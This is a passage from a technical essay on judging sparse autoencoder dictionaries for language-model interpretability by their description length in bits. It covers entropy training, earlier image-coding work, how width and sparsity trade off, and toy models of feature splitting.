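The bit count is hard to minimize directly because training adjusts weights by following gradients, and rounding has no useful gradient. Strengths of 2.30 and 2.31 both round to 2, so a small weight change that moves a strength from one to the other leaves the bit count the same. The count changes only when a strength crosses a rounding boundary, and then it jumps. Entropy also depends on how often each value occurs across the data. The usual sparsity penalty is easier to use because it can be computed from one input at a time.

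Researchers in image compression faced the rounding problem earlier. *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (2016) replaces rounding during training with random noise as wide as the rounding step, so that the estimated bit count changes smoothly. *Efficient and Effective Context-Based Convolutional Entropy Modeling for Image Compression* (2019) describes another option, rounding as usual when computing the output but treating rounding as a smooth function when computing the gradient.

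Adding noise to estimate the bit count is probably a poor fit for SAEs. *Beyond Learned Metadata-based Raw Image Reconstruction* (2023) deals with image codes that are mostly at or near zero, and finds that the noise keeps the estimated bit count well above zero however good the code is. A value that is always zero should take no bits, but adding noise makes it look uncertain. In an SAE with 25,000 latents and 65 active, more than 99% of the strengths are zero on any one input, so even a small overestimate for each would add up.

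Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of varying strengths by allowing each latent only two values, 0 and 1. They compute how often each latent is on in a batch of 512 activations, and add an entropy term based on these rates to the reconstruction loss. For the gradient, they replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also penalise latents that rise and fall together, because separate entropies only add up to the true total if the latents are independent. (As printed, their formula includes only the −p log₂ p half of the on-off entropy. For a latent that is on 10% of the time, that gives 0.33 bits instead of 0.47.)

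The first test used artificial data with a known entropy. Each vector was made by randomly including or leaving out each of r perpendicular directions and summing those included, so describing it takes r bits. The trained autoencoder's entropy was close to r. It was clearly higher without the entropy and independence terms, so training with them found a shorter code.

Results were mixed on activations from Llama 3.2, a family of small language models from Meta. At layer 11 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the binary autoencoder had 5,464 latents in regular use, compared with 3,417 for a TopK SAE, and its reconstruction error was only slightly higher. It also had fewer latents that fire on a large share of tokens. But a language model gave its latents a lower average interpretability score, 0.36 against 0.44. Cho and colleagues attribute this to complex features that are hard to put into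 words. That is possible, but the latents could also be less clear.

They also measured how much storage the code saves. At layer 5, it reduced a set of activations from 16,713 MB to 141 MB, but the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the originals (1 would mean identical directions). Making the entropy and independence terms a hundred times weaker increased the storage to 170 MB and the similarity to 0.75. The same trade-off appeared at all four layers they tested.

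One-bit latents are a serious restriction because a concept that comes in degrees needs several of them. Cho and colleagues tried combining each group of bits into a single strength before decoding, while still computing the entropy on the individual bits. With four bits per strength, the error at layer 11 fell from 0.0110 to 0.0066, and the number of latents in regular use fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They think this is because one-bit latents for different degrees of the same concept merge into one.

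These experiments show that training on entropy is feasible, at least in this simplified form. Cho and colleagues did not compare the description lengths of their autoencoder and ordinary SAEs at the same tolerance, so the experiments don't show whether training on entropy finds better dictionaries by the MDL criterion.

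## What image coding learned from choosing dictionaries by code length

Image researchers chose dictionaries by code length long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. An 8-by-8 patch of grey pixels is a list of 64 numbers, much like an activation, and a dictionary rebuilds it as a weighted sum of small patterns. These patterns, which image researchers call atoms or basis functions, correspond to latents.

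### An autoencoder trained on bits

The idea of training an autoencoder to save bits goes back to 1993, when Hinton and Zemel described it in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*. They imagined a sender who transmits the hidden units' activities and then the reconstruction error, so that the receiver can recover the input exactly. Their training loss is the total number of bits needed to send both. They left out the bits for the decoder's weights, as Ayonrinde and colleagues later did for SAEs.

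Two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and vector quantization, are special cases. PCA rebuilds each input from a fixed number of directions and minimises the squared error, without counting the bits needed to encode the strengths. Vector quantization replaces each input with one of m stored patterns, so its code takes at most log₂ m bits. Hinton and Zemel wanted a method between the two, with several units active at once but a short code.

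They tested this on images of 8 by 12 pixels, each showing a smooth curve through five points at random heights. Their network had four groups of six units, with one unit active in each group. On new images, it needed 25 bits in total, 7 for the code and 18 for the error. A single group of 24 units needed 40 bits, 4 for the code and 36 for the error. Each of the four groups had learned to represent the height of one segment of the curve. The shorter total description therefore used parts that a person can understand, although the images were built from such parts.

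They also showed that having a choice of codes saves bits. If two codes describe an input equally well, the sender can let one bit of some unrelated message decide between them. Once the receiver has all the data, they can rerun the training, work out what the choice was, and recover that bit. The expected cost is

F = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ − H

Here Eᵢ is the number of bits needed to send code i and its error, pᵢ is the probability that the sender picks that code, and H is the entropy of the choice. The usual count for SAEs leaves out the entropy term, so it would overstate the number of bits needed if several sets of latents rebuilt an activation equally well.

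A short total description length does not always mean a sparse code. In a companion paper, *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton used the same principle to develop highly redundant codes, in which many units jointly represent a quantity.

### Comparing dictionaries in bits per pixel

In *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) learned dictionaries from photographs of nature and compared them with standard ones. They estimated the number of bits needed to encode image patches in two ways, both at a precision of about 7.8 bits per pixel. One estimate uses the probability that the dictionary's model assigns to each patch, so it includes the extra bits due to a poor fit. The other is the entropy of the rounded coefficients, which leaves those bits out.

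| Dictionary | Bits per pixel, including misfit | Bits per pixel, entropy only |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 64 latents | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| PCA | 5.43 | 5.22 |
| Fourier (waves) | 5.48 | 5.34 |
| Gabor functions fitted to the learned latents | 5.86 | 3.60 |
| Single pixels | 5.79 | 5.77 |
| Learned, 128 latents | 6.28 | 6.81 |

The learned dictionary also compared well with the JPEG image format, which took about 4.36 bits per pixel at the same precision. Most of its latents looked like short edges at particular positions and angles. Lewicki and Olshausen approximated them with Gabor functions, which are striped patterns that fade towards the sides. The dictionary of Gabor functions had the lowest entropy of all, but only because it could not rebuild the patches accurately enough.

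They found the same problem on artificial images made of independent pixels, where single pixels are the right dictionary by construction. The right dictionary and the fitted Gabor functions had almost equal entropies, at 4.87 and 4.88 bits per pixel. Including the misfit raised these to 4.89 and 9.65. Comparing SAEs by entropy could go wrong in the same way if they aren't held to the same tolerance.

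Doubling the width made the code longer. The entropy per latent fell from 4.11 bits to about 3.4, but there were twice as many latents to encode. Lewicki and Olshausen think this is partly because their model treats the strengths as independent and does not allow for many of them being exactly zero. A rough calculation suggests that the high precision mattered too. Their method in effect picks 64 of the 128 latents for each patch, and identifying these takes about 124 bits, or 1.9 bits per pixel. An SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active uses a far smaller fraction of its latents, so this result gives little reason to expect narrow SAEs to produce shorter codes than wide ones.

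The learned dictionary also helped remove noise. Lewicki and Olshausen added noise to an image until its signal-to-noise ratio was 3.9 decibels. The learned dictionary raised the ratio to 9.5 decibels, compared with 8.6 for the Wiener filter, a standard method.

### How little the edges save

The edge-shaped latents attracted attention because they resemble the patterns that neurons in the visual cortex respond to, which suggested that the cortex is organised to encode images efficiently. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) measured how much the edges improve coding efficiency.

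They compared independent component analysis (ICA), which also learns edge-shaped patterns, with methods that only remove pairwise correlations, such as PCA, whose patterns are not oriented edges. One of their measures matches the first estimate used by Lewicki and Olshausen, up to a constant. ICA removed only about 3% more redundancy than a randomly chosen transformation that removes pairwise correlations. When they plotted the bits needed at each level of error, ICA did worse than PCA.

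They also fitted a model with only two parameters that ignores the shape of the patterns. It described the data significantly better than the model behind ICA did.

These results conflict with some earlier studies, which reported gains of around 20% for grey images and over 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues, who published their own code and data, say that many of those studies give too little detail to explain the difference.

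This is a problem for using description length to find readable dictionaries. People easily recognise an oriented edge, but the orientation hardly shortens the code. If activations are like images in this respect, an easily understood dictionary and an obscure one could have nearly the same description length. However, this comparison covered only linear transformations without a sparsifying step. Choosing a few latents from a wide dictionary could make a larger difference to code length.

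### Letting the total choose sparsity and width

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used the bit count to choose the dictionary itself. They counted the bits needed to encode which latents are active, their signs and strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary. Because the code identifies the active latents separately, zeros take few bits, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Lewicki and Olshausen had identified.

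The total code length first determines how many latents to use on each patch. The encoder starts with none, tries adding each latent, and keeps the one that gives the shortest total. It stops when no addition shortens the total. Each latent must save more bits on the error than it takes to encode its identity, sign and strength, so nobody has to set K or a sparsity penalty.

In their longer paper, Ramírez and Sapiro choose the width in a similar way. The growing version works as follows:

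1. Start with an empty dictionary, so that all the data counts as error.
2. Add a latent in the direction that accounts for the most remaining error.
3. Re-encode every patch and readjust all the latents, alternating until they settle.
4. If the total has fallen, go back to step 2. Otherwise, drop the last latent and stop.

The pruning version starts with a wide dictionary, trains it, and removes the least-used latents until the total code length stops falling. On a large set of photographs, it began with 256 latents and kept 250, about four times the number of pixels in a patch. The code averaged 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 for the uncompressed images.

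Ramírez and Sapiro also tried three versions of the search on a single test image called "Boats":

| Search | Latents kept | Bits per pixel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 s |
| Growing, fully readjusted each time | 34 | 5.19 | 800 s |
| Growing, partly readjusted each time | 20 | 5.22 | 150 s |

The widest dictionary is the best of the three by the MDL criterion, but it has 8.5 times as many latents as the narrowest and saves less than 2% of the bits. For someone who has to learn what each latent means, 20 latents would probably be a much better choice.

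### Removing noise and recognising textures

Noise has no regularities, so a short code tends to leave it out. Ramírez and Sapiro learned a dictionary from a noisy image, encoded the image's overlapping patches, and averaged the results. One variant of the method uses the fewest bits that keep the error within a limit set by the noise level, much like the MDL criterion with its tolerance. The other minimises the total bits, including those for the error, and then recovers some of the detail left in the error.

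They compared these with an earlier MDL method and with K-SVD, a dictionary method that depends on several carefully tuned settings. The table gives average scores in decibels over four standard images. Higher is better, and one extra decibel means about 21% less squared error.

| Method | Weaker noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest bits within an error limit | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Fewest total bits | 33.8 | 30.7 |
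| K-SVD | 34.5 | 31.1 |
| Earlier MDL method | 31.1 | 28.0 |

Choosing by code length therefore worked about as well as tuning by hand. The variant with the error limit usually scored higher, but Ramírez and Sapiro thought the other variant produced more pleasing pictures with fewer artefacts. Blau and Michaeli studied other cases where the copy with the least error is not the one that looks best.

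For classification, they learned a separate dictionary for each of several textures. In an image made up of these textures, they then assigned each pixel to the texture whose dictionary gave the shortest code for the surrounding patch. This classified 77% of pixels correctly. Averaging the code lengths over all patches within 20 pixels raised the accuracy to 95.3%. The improvement makes sense because training had minimised the average code length over many patches, which is a poor guide to the code length of any single patch.

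Neighbouring patches tend to share latents, and the code can also use this. In the 2010 paper, Ramírez and Sapiro predicted whether a latent would be active from whether it was active in the patches above, to the left and above left. This reduced the error rate in texture classification from 8.5% to 7.5%. Neighbouring tokens in a text may share latents too. If they do, the usual count for SAEs overstates the identity bits, because it treats each token separately.

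The shortest code can divide a scene differently from how a person would. Ramírez and Sapiro also split surveillance video into a background, made from a few fixed images, and a remainder that should contain the people. They used the number of background images that gave the shortest code. For a lobby, this was ten, and the images captured the room and its changing light but left out the people walking by. For a shopping mall it was seven, but some images contained ghostly figures of people who had stood still for a while. Storing a motionless person as background saves bits, even though a viewer would count them as part of the crowd.

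### Penalising every latent that is ever used

Two recent papers build the cost of the dictionary into the training loss. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimise

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all strengths) + λ₂ × (sum over latents of each one's largest strength in the dataset)

The last term is zero for a latent that never fires. Once a latent has fired strongly on one patch, using it again at the same or lower strength adds nothing to this term. Training therefore tends to reuse a few latents and leave the rest unused. Zhao and colleagues interpret the last term as the description length of the model and the other two as the description length of the data.

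This is only an analogy, because the penalty doesn't measure bits. A latent whose largest strength is 0.2 adds a fifth as much to the penalty as one that reaches 1, but sending either latent's direction would take the same number of bits.

The penalty produces compact dictionaries. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, trained several methods on 2,000 small image patches. Their method used 19 latents, with a root-mean-square error of 0.099. A JumpReLU SAE used 61 latents, with an error of 0.104, but trained in 3 seconds, while theirs took 44. When they increased the number of available latents from 32 to 512, the number their method used rose only from 13 to 24.

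They also applied the method to the activations that a vision encoder passes to the language model in LLaVA-1.5, a system that answers questions about images. Compressing these activations eightfold lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 78.5% to 76.9%, and extra training raised it to 78.2%. This shows that the compressed activations kept most of the information needed for the task. They did not test whether a person could understand the latents.

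The penalty may remove latents that matter for interpretability. By their analysis, it falls most heavily on latents active on only a few inputs, which they regard as probable noise. But in a language model, a latent that fires on one token in a million may represent a real but rare concept.

### From pixels to activations

The methods for counting bits apply to activations with few changes. The pruning search does too, since a researcher can train a wide SAE and remove latents afterwards. Growing a dictionary one latent at a time is less practical, because an SAE with 16,384 latents would need thousands of rounds of readjustment, each over a very large number of activations.

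Setting the tolerance is harder for activations because they have no built-in precision. Pixels in these images, by contrast, are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a lossless code only needs to be exact to the nearest whole number. In denoising, the noise level suggests how much error to allow.

Image researchers could also check their results against a right answer, such as the clean photograph or the true map of textures. None asked people to rate how understandable the latents were. Their results support code length as a way to set sparsity and width without hand-tuning, but good denoising or texture recognition is not evidence that a dictionary is easy to interpret. Activations from a real network have no clean original or true map, so a comparable check needs artificial data whose features the researcher has chosen.

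## Which widths and sparsities the bit count prefers

At a given tolerance, a wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each active latent takes more bits to identify. Widening lowers the earlier upper bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D), only if L0 falls by a larger factor than B + log₂ D rises.

### What a doubling has to save

Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per strength, each active latent then takes 22.61 bits instead of 21.61. The total stays at 1,405 bits if L0 falls to 1,405 / 22.61 ≈ 62.1. Doubling therefore shortens the code if it lowers L0 by more than 4.4%, or about three latents. In general, L0 has to fall by a fraction greater than

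1 / (B + log₂ D + 1)

With the exact subset count, the threshold for this SAE is about 6%. Doubling the width still adds about 65 bits, but removing an active latent saves only 16.6 bits instead of 22.6, so doubling breaks even only if it reduces the number of active latents by about four. Grouping latents lowers the threshold. In the block dictionaries that Fel and colleagues study, one label identifies a whole block, so doubling the width adds one bit per active block. If the 25,000 latents came in blocks of four, the threshold under the simple bound would be about 2.4%.

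The threshold falls slowly as the dictionary widens. At 7 bits per strength, it is 5.6% for 1,024 latents and 3.6% for a million. If every doubling lowered L0 by the same percentage, then once one doubling shortened the code, all later ones would too. A best finite width exists only if the percentage reduction shrinks until it stays below the threshold.

### What doublings save in practice

Several groups have measured how reconstruction error depends on width and sparsity. They did not count bits, but their formulas imply how far L0 can fall when the width doubles and the error stays the same.

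The most detailed formula comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4 and fitted

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln D − 0.042 ln K ln D) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The error is a fraction of the activations' variance. Its first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, while its second depends only on K, the number of active latents. At K = 64 and D = 25,000 latents, the terms are 0.257 and 0.188, which give an error of 0.444. With 50,000 latents, K can fall to about 38 before the error returns to 0.444. This 40% reduction in K is nine times the threshold and shortens the code from 1,383 bits to about 866.

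Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across widths, because wider dictionaries have "a looser information bottleneck". By the bit count, each doubling of width loosens the bottleneck by one bit per active latent, which is small compared with a 40% saving.

The savings are even larger for cross-layer transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict the outputs of a network's MLP blocks (one of the two main kinds of component in a language model) across all layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Layer TopK* that the error falls in proportion to D^−0.16 and K^−0.13. Doubling the width therefore lets K fall to 2^(−0.16/0.13) ≈ 0.43 of its previous value at the same error, a saving of 57%. This figure is rough because they varied width and sparsity separately, each over only a fourfold range. But with the same exponent for K, doubling the width would meet the 4.4%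 threshold even if it lowered the error by just 0.6%.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives separate formulas for error as a function of dictionary width D at K = 16, 32 and 64 active latents, fitted to SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. For astronomy, the error is 0.46 × D^−0.15 at K = 64 and 0.49 × D^−0.13 at K = 32. Starting from 8,192 latents, halving K from 64 to 32 at equal error requires a dictionary about 6.5 times as wide, or 2.7 doublings, so each doubling reduces K by about 23%. Across both halvings of K and both subjects, astronomy and computer science, the reduction per doubling ranges from about 17% to 28%.

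A drop in L0 may have causes other than width. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes cases where an SAE with half as many latents, trained for twice as long, had a 30% lower L0 and nearly the same error, so the narrower dictionary had the shorter code. A researcher who compares two widths without training both SAEs well could easily get the wrong answer, because a difference in training can change L0 by several times the threshold.

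The savings may also depend on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar formulas to 844 published SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 language models. Increasing the width reduced the error fastest about five-sixths of the way through the model, and more slowly in the middle and final layers. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from that relative depth, so their 40% could be too optimistic for other layers.

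Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the set of activations. A few directions can span a flat region exactly, but they leave an error on a curved one. In an experiment on 150 artificial surfaces, SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces, the error at the largest width tested increased with curvature. The error that extra width could not remove was also higher where the activations were more curved, at six Gemma layers with enough widths to estimate it.

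An error floor of this kind eventually makes further doublings of the dictionary's width wasteful. In the GPT-4 formula, the second term is the floor, and it rises as K falls. At a tolerance of 0.20, a dictionary of any width needs at least about 30 active latents. Once L0 is close to that limit, another doubling adds about 30 bits and saves almost nothing.

### Precision and tolerance

Removing an active latent saves the bits that identify it and the bits that encode its strength. Each removal saves more bits when strengths are encoded more precisely, so greater precision favours wide dictionaries with few active latents. The table shows this effect for four invented dictionaries with the same error.

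| Width | L0 | Bits at B = 2 | Bits at B = 7 | Bits at B = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 80 | 1,120 | 1,520 | 1,920 |
| 8,192 | 75 | 1,125 | 1,500 | 1,875 |
| 16,384 | 72 | 1,152 | 1,512 | 1,872 |
| 32,768 | 71 | 1,207 | 1,562 | 1,917 |

The best width is 4,096 at 2 bits per strength, 8,192 at 7 bits and 16,384 at 12 bits. In each case the second-best width has a bit count within 1% of the best, so a small error in measuring L0 could change the choice.

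A stricter tolerance requires finer rounding, so it favours wider dictionaries through B. It also requires more active latents, and in the GPT-4 formula, widening the dictionary saves a larger share of them as their number grows. Doubling the width from 25,000 saves 36% of the active latents at K = 32 and 44% at K = 128.

At a fixed width and precision, the number of bits is proportional to L0, so the best dictionary is the sparsest one that meets the tolerance. Anthropic gives figures for three SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the same one-layer model with different sparsity penalties. At 7 bits per strength, each active latent takes 24 bits.

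| L0 | Error (share of variance) | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6 | 3.1% | 2,391 |
| 38.7 | 6.6% | 929 |
| 20.1 | 13.1% | 482 |

The MDL criterion would select the SAE with 20 active latents at an error tolerance of 15%, and the one with about 100 at a tolerance of 5%. Someone therefore has to decide how much error is acceptable before the criterion can determine how sparse a dictionary should be.

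### When two dictionaries swap places

Each dictionary has a rate–distortion curve, which gives its error at each number of bits. If one dictionary's curve is below another's everywhere, that dictionary needs fewer bits at any error tolerance. If the curves cross, which dictionary is better depends on the tolerance.

The two invented dictionaries from the discussion of tolerance show how a crossing arises. The wide one has four times as many latents and less error before rounding. The narrow one needs two fewer bits to identify each latent, so at the same total number of bits it has two more bits for each strength.

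Those two bits matter most when bits are scarce, because rounding then causes much of the error. As the bit budget grows, rounding comes to matter very little, and the wide dictionary does better because it has less error before rounding. The curves cross at about 671 bits and an error of 0.103. Such a crossing is possible whenever one dictionary takes fewer bits to identify its latents and the other has less error before rounding.

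Gao and colleagues found a real example of curves that cross when they varied the number of active latents after training. An SAE trained with TopK improved as this number rose to K and slightly beyond, but then became substantially worse. Another version, trained on a combination of two losses with K and 4K active latents, was slightly worse at K but kept improving as they added latents. If the two versions have the same width and precision, their bits are proportional to the number of active latents, so their rate–distortion curves cross. This doesn't establish that curves cross between SAEs of different widths, which Ayonrinde and colleagues expected but had not tested.

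The reader who raised the question saw a possible use for crossing curves. One SAE could give a coarse description of an activation, and another could add the detail. Ayonrinde and colleagues would rather find a single SAE with the right properties, perhaps one that arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

### The GPT-2 comparison

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the best dictionary lies between two extremes, which they illustrate with GPT-2. One extreme sends the 768 numbers of each activation directly. The other uses a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible context of 128 tokens, so exactly one latent is active each time. They estimate that the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, far below their figures for both extremes, but those figures are too high.

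| Code | Published bits per token | Recalculated bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 65 of 25,000 latents active | 1,405 | 1,405, or 1,102 with the exact subset count |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | At most 1,473 at the SAE's accuracy |
| One latent per context | 13,993 | 2,006, or about 620 if likelier contexts get shorter codewords |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible 128-token contexts, and naming one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. A reader of the online version got this number and asked where the paper's figure of 13,993 came from. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a strength. But their formula adds the bits for the strength, which gives 1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006. As they pointed out, even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs, but the gap is much smaller than the published figures suggest.

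They also acknowledged that the illustration treats all latents as equally common, and expected SAEs to do even better without that assumption. However, dropping it helps the context dictionary more, because most sequences of 128 random tokens are gibberish that never occurs. GPT-2's average prediction loss on web text is about 3.3 nats, or 4.8 bits, per token. If the sender uses GPT-2's predictions to give more likely contexts shorter codewords, naming a context takes about 610 bits on average. Adding 7 bits for the strength brings the total to about 620, less than half the SAE's 1,405, and the reconstruction is exact.

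Raw activations take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues admit that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the raw activations are treated as exact. A fair comparison allows both the same error. For a given variance and squared error, a Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve, takes the most bits to send. By the formula that Fel and colleagues use for leftover error, sending it takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per number if the error is 7% of the variance, or about 1,473 bits for all 768 numbers. Against that figure, the SAE's saving falls from 74% to about 5%.

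The formula assumes an ideal code that encodes many activations together. Rounding each number separately and then using an entropy code takes about a quarter of a bit more per number, which raises the total to roughly 1,670 bits. The SAE would then save about 16%, or about a third if the subsets are counted exactly.

1,473 bits is an upper limit, and activations may need far fewer if most of their variance lies in a few directions. Suppose 77 of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance, spread evenly among them, and the other directions shared the rest equally. The limit would then be about 500 bits. Without measuring the activations, we can't tell whether this SAE compresses them better than a simpler code that just sends the directions with the most variance more precisely.

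Independent additivity isn't a reason to prefer the SAE to the neurons either. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that raw activations satisfy it, since each neuron adds its own contribution, although elsewhere in the paper they call dense activations entangled and uninterpretable. Any preference for the SAE therefore has to be based on whether people can understand its latents, which the bit count doesn't measure.

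If the decoder can be anything, the sender can do much better than any of these codes by sending the text itself, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token. The receiver can then run GPT-2 on the text to get the exact activations, but nobody would learn anything about how GPT-2 works from this.

### A dictionary that memorises the data

The context dictionary has a latent for every context that could occur, but a dictionary only needs to cover the contexts in the dataset. If the dataset has a billion activations, the sender can give each one its own latent, equal to that activation. The strength is always 1, so it takes no bits, and naming one latent out of a billion takes log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 30 bits. This code reconstructs every activation exactly with about 2% of the SAE's bits.

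Dorrell shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) that the usual training loss, which penalises the sum of the strengths, also has a solution of this kind when every direction has length one. Suppose an activation uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, for a sum of 7. A single latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 5. With no limit on width, replacing every combination in this way never increases the loss, so a dictionary with one latent per activation is among the best possible. It may need fewer, because activations on the same ray from the offset can share a latent.

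A dictionary wide enough to cover every possible activation would not need training. Gao and colleagues note that, at infinite width, their TopK SAEs reconstruct perfectly with their random initial directions. But the resulting code would not be short. A dictionary needs roughly 2¹⁴⁷³ latents to cover 768-dimensional Gaussian activations with an error of 7% and one active latent. Naming one of those latents takes 1,473 bits, the same as sending the activation directly. The memorising dictionary takes only 30 bits because it covers only the activations in the dataset.

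The standard bit count can't exclude this dictionary because it leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. Mencattini and colleagues also treat the dictionary as "shared infrastructure" that does not count towards the rate. Leaving it out works if the width is fixed, but a memorising dictionary gets wider as the data grows. At 8 bits per number, each latent takes 6,144 bits to send and is used for only one token. Including the decoder brings the total to about 6,174 bits per token, which is more than it takes to send the raw activations.

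The other remedy is to measure the error on activations outside the training data. The memorising dictionary has no latent for a new activation, and the closest stored activation is unlikely to be within the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend held-out data when the dataset is small, and say in a footnote that their criterion cannot always exclude such trivial solutions. The memorising dictionary is a reason to use held-out data with large datasets too.

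Held-out data only excludes dictionaries that fail to generalise, however. It doesn't limit the width of those that do, whereas counting the dictionary's bits does. The table applies the GPT-4 formula at an error of 0.444, with 7 bits per strength. The cost of the dictionary assumes 768 numbers per latent, 8 bits per number and a billion tokens. (GPT-4's activations are probably longer, which would make wide dictionaries more expensive.)

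| Active latents | Width needed | Message bits per token | Dictionary bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25,000 | 1,383 | 0.2 | 1,383 |
| 32 | 67,000 | 737 | 0.4 | 737 |
| 16 | 290,000 | 402 | 1.8 | 404 |
| 8 | 2.9 million | 228 | 18 | 246 |
| 4 | 195 million | 138 | 1,200 | 1,338 |

If we count only the bits in the message, the total keeps falling until the dictionary has about three trillion latents, with two active. Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary as well moves the minimum to about five million latents, with about seven active. Extrapolating this far is risky because small errors in the fitted exponents greatly change the required width. But the comparison suggests that, for large language models, counting only the message sets no practical limit on width. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed the MDL criterion partly to avoid extremely wide dictionaries,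 and by this formula it would do so only if it included the dictionary's bits.

At the ten minutes per latent assumed earlier, a person would need about 420 years of full-time work to learn even five million latents.

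## Toy models where counting bits and counting active latents disagree

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well but divide them among latents differently, and the one with the lower L0 may need more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe two cases, both with features that are either present or absent. Strengths therefore take no bits and every reconstruction is exact, so the dictionaries differ only in L0 and in the bits needed to identify the active latents.

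### Two features, three latents

Suppose feature A adds the vector a to an activation and feature B adds the vector b. The possible activations are 0, a, b and a + b. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both latents fire on a + b. Another has three latents that never fire together: "A without B" in direction a, "B without A" in direction b, and "both" in direction a + b.

An ordinary SAE can learn the three-latent version. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the encoder can compute x − y, y − x and x + y − 1 for an activation (x, y), and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Only the third latent fires on (1, 1), and only the first fires on (1, 0).

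Splitting the features this way always lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together, because one latent then fires instead of two. Its effect on code length depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each feature occurs on 10% of inputs and the two are independent, so they occur together on 1%. Each latent in the two-latent dictionary takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, or 0.938 in total. The three exclusive latents, for A alone, B alone and both, fire on 9%, 9% and 1% of inputs and take 0.4365, 0.4365 and 0.0808 bits, or 0.954 in total. Splitting therefore lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes the code longer.

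If A and B instead occur together on 5% of inputs, each exclusive latent fires on 5%. L0 falls to 0.15 and the total falls to 0.859 bits, so both measures favour splitting. Splitting breaks even in bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the chance rate.

For rare features, the break-even point has a simple form. Splitting shortens the code once the two features occur together more than about e ≈ 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. In terms of correlation, that is about 1.7 times the probability of either feature. (The longer online version of the paper gives a rough threshold equal to the probability itself.)

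Features of language can easily meet this condition. If two features each occur on one token in a thousand, they would co-occur on one token in a million by chance. Splitting already shortens the code if they co-occur on three in a million, which is a correlation of only about 0.002. Related words and topics often co-occur far more than that. If the two features co-occur on ten tokens in a million, the extra latent saves about 19,000 bits over a billion tokens. This is about three times the 6,144 bits needed to send its direction, so splitting still shortens the total code when the dictionary's bits are counted.

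Equal strengths can further lower the threshold at which splitting shortens the code. Suppose A and B occur independently but have equal strengths whenever both are present, perhaps because the whole activation is larger on some tokens. The code then includes the same strength twice with the two-latent dictionary, but only once with the "both" latent. In the example with 10% frequencies, splitting adds only 1.6 identity bits per joint occurrence, so it shortens the code if encoding a strength takes more than 1.6 bits. If the strengths vary independently, a single latent can't reproduce both, and splitting raises the error.

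Ayonrinde and colleagues call splitting undesirable when the new latent is just a sparser combination of existing directions, and desirable when it adds a natural concept that the dictionary previously represented badly. By that definition, the "both" latent is undesirable at any frequency, yet the MDL criterion selects it when A and B are correlated enough. They claim only that the criterion can limit such splitting. They also note that in a dictionary of fixed width, a composite latent takes a slot that could have gone to something else, perhaps a new direction that would reduce the error, so the condition for splitting is stricter.

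A frequent combination can also deserve its own name. English has the word "thunderstorm" because thunder, rain and lightning often occur together. But two features that occur together on three tokens in a million instead of one hardly form a concept, and the bit count doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Animals and birds

In the second case, one feature implies the other. Suppose animals occur on 20% of inputs and birds on 5%. The activation is *a* for an animal that isn't a bird and *a* + *b* for a bird, so *b* represents what distinguishes birds from other animals.

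A dictionary with exclusive latents has a "generic animal" latent with direction a, which fires on 15% of inputs, and a "bird" latent with direction a + b, which fires on 5%. Its L0 is 0.20, and its code takes H(0.15) + H(0.05) = 0.896 bits.

The alternative is a parent latent, "animal", in direction a, and a child latent, "bird", in direction b. The sender first reports whether "animal" is on and mentions "bird" only if it is. A quarter of the animals are birds, so the code takes

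H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884 bits

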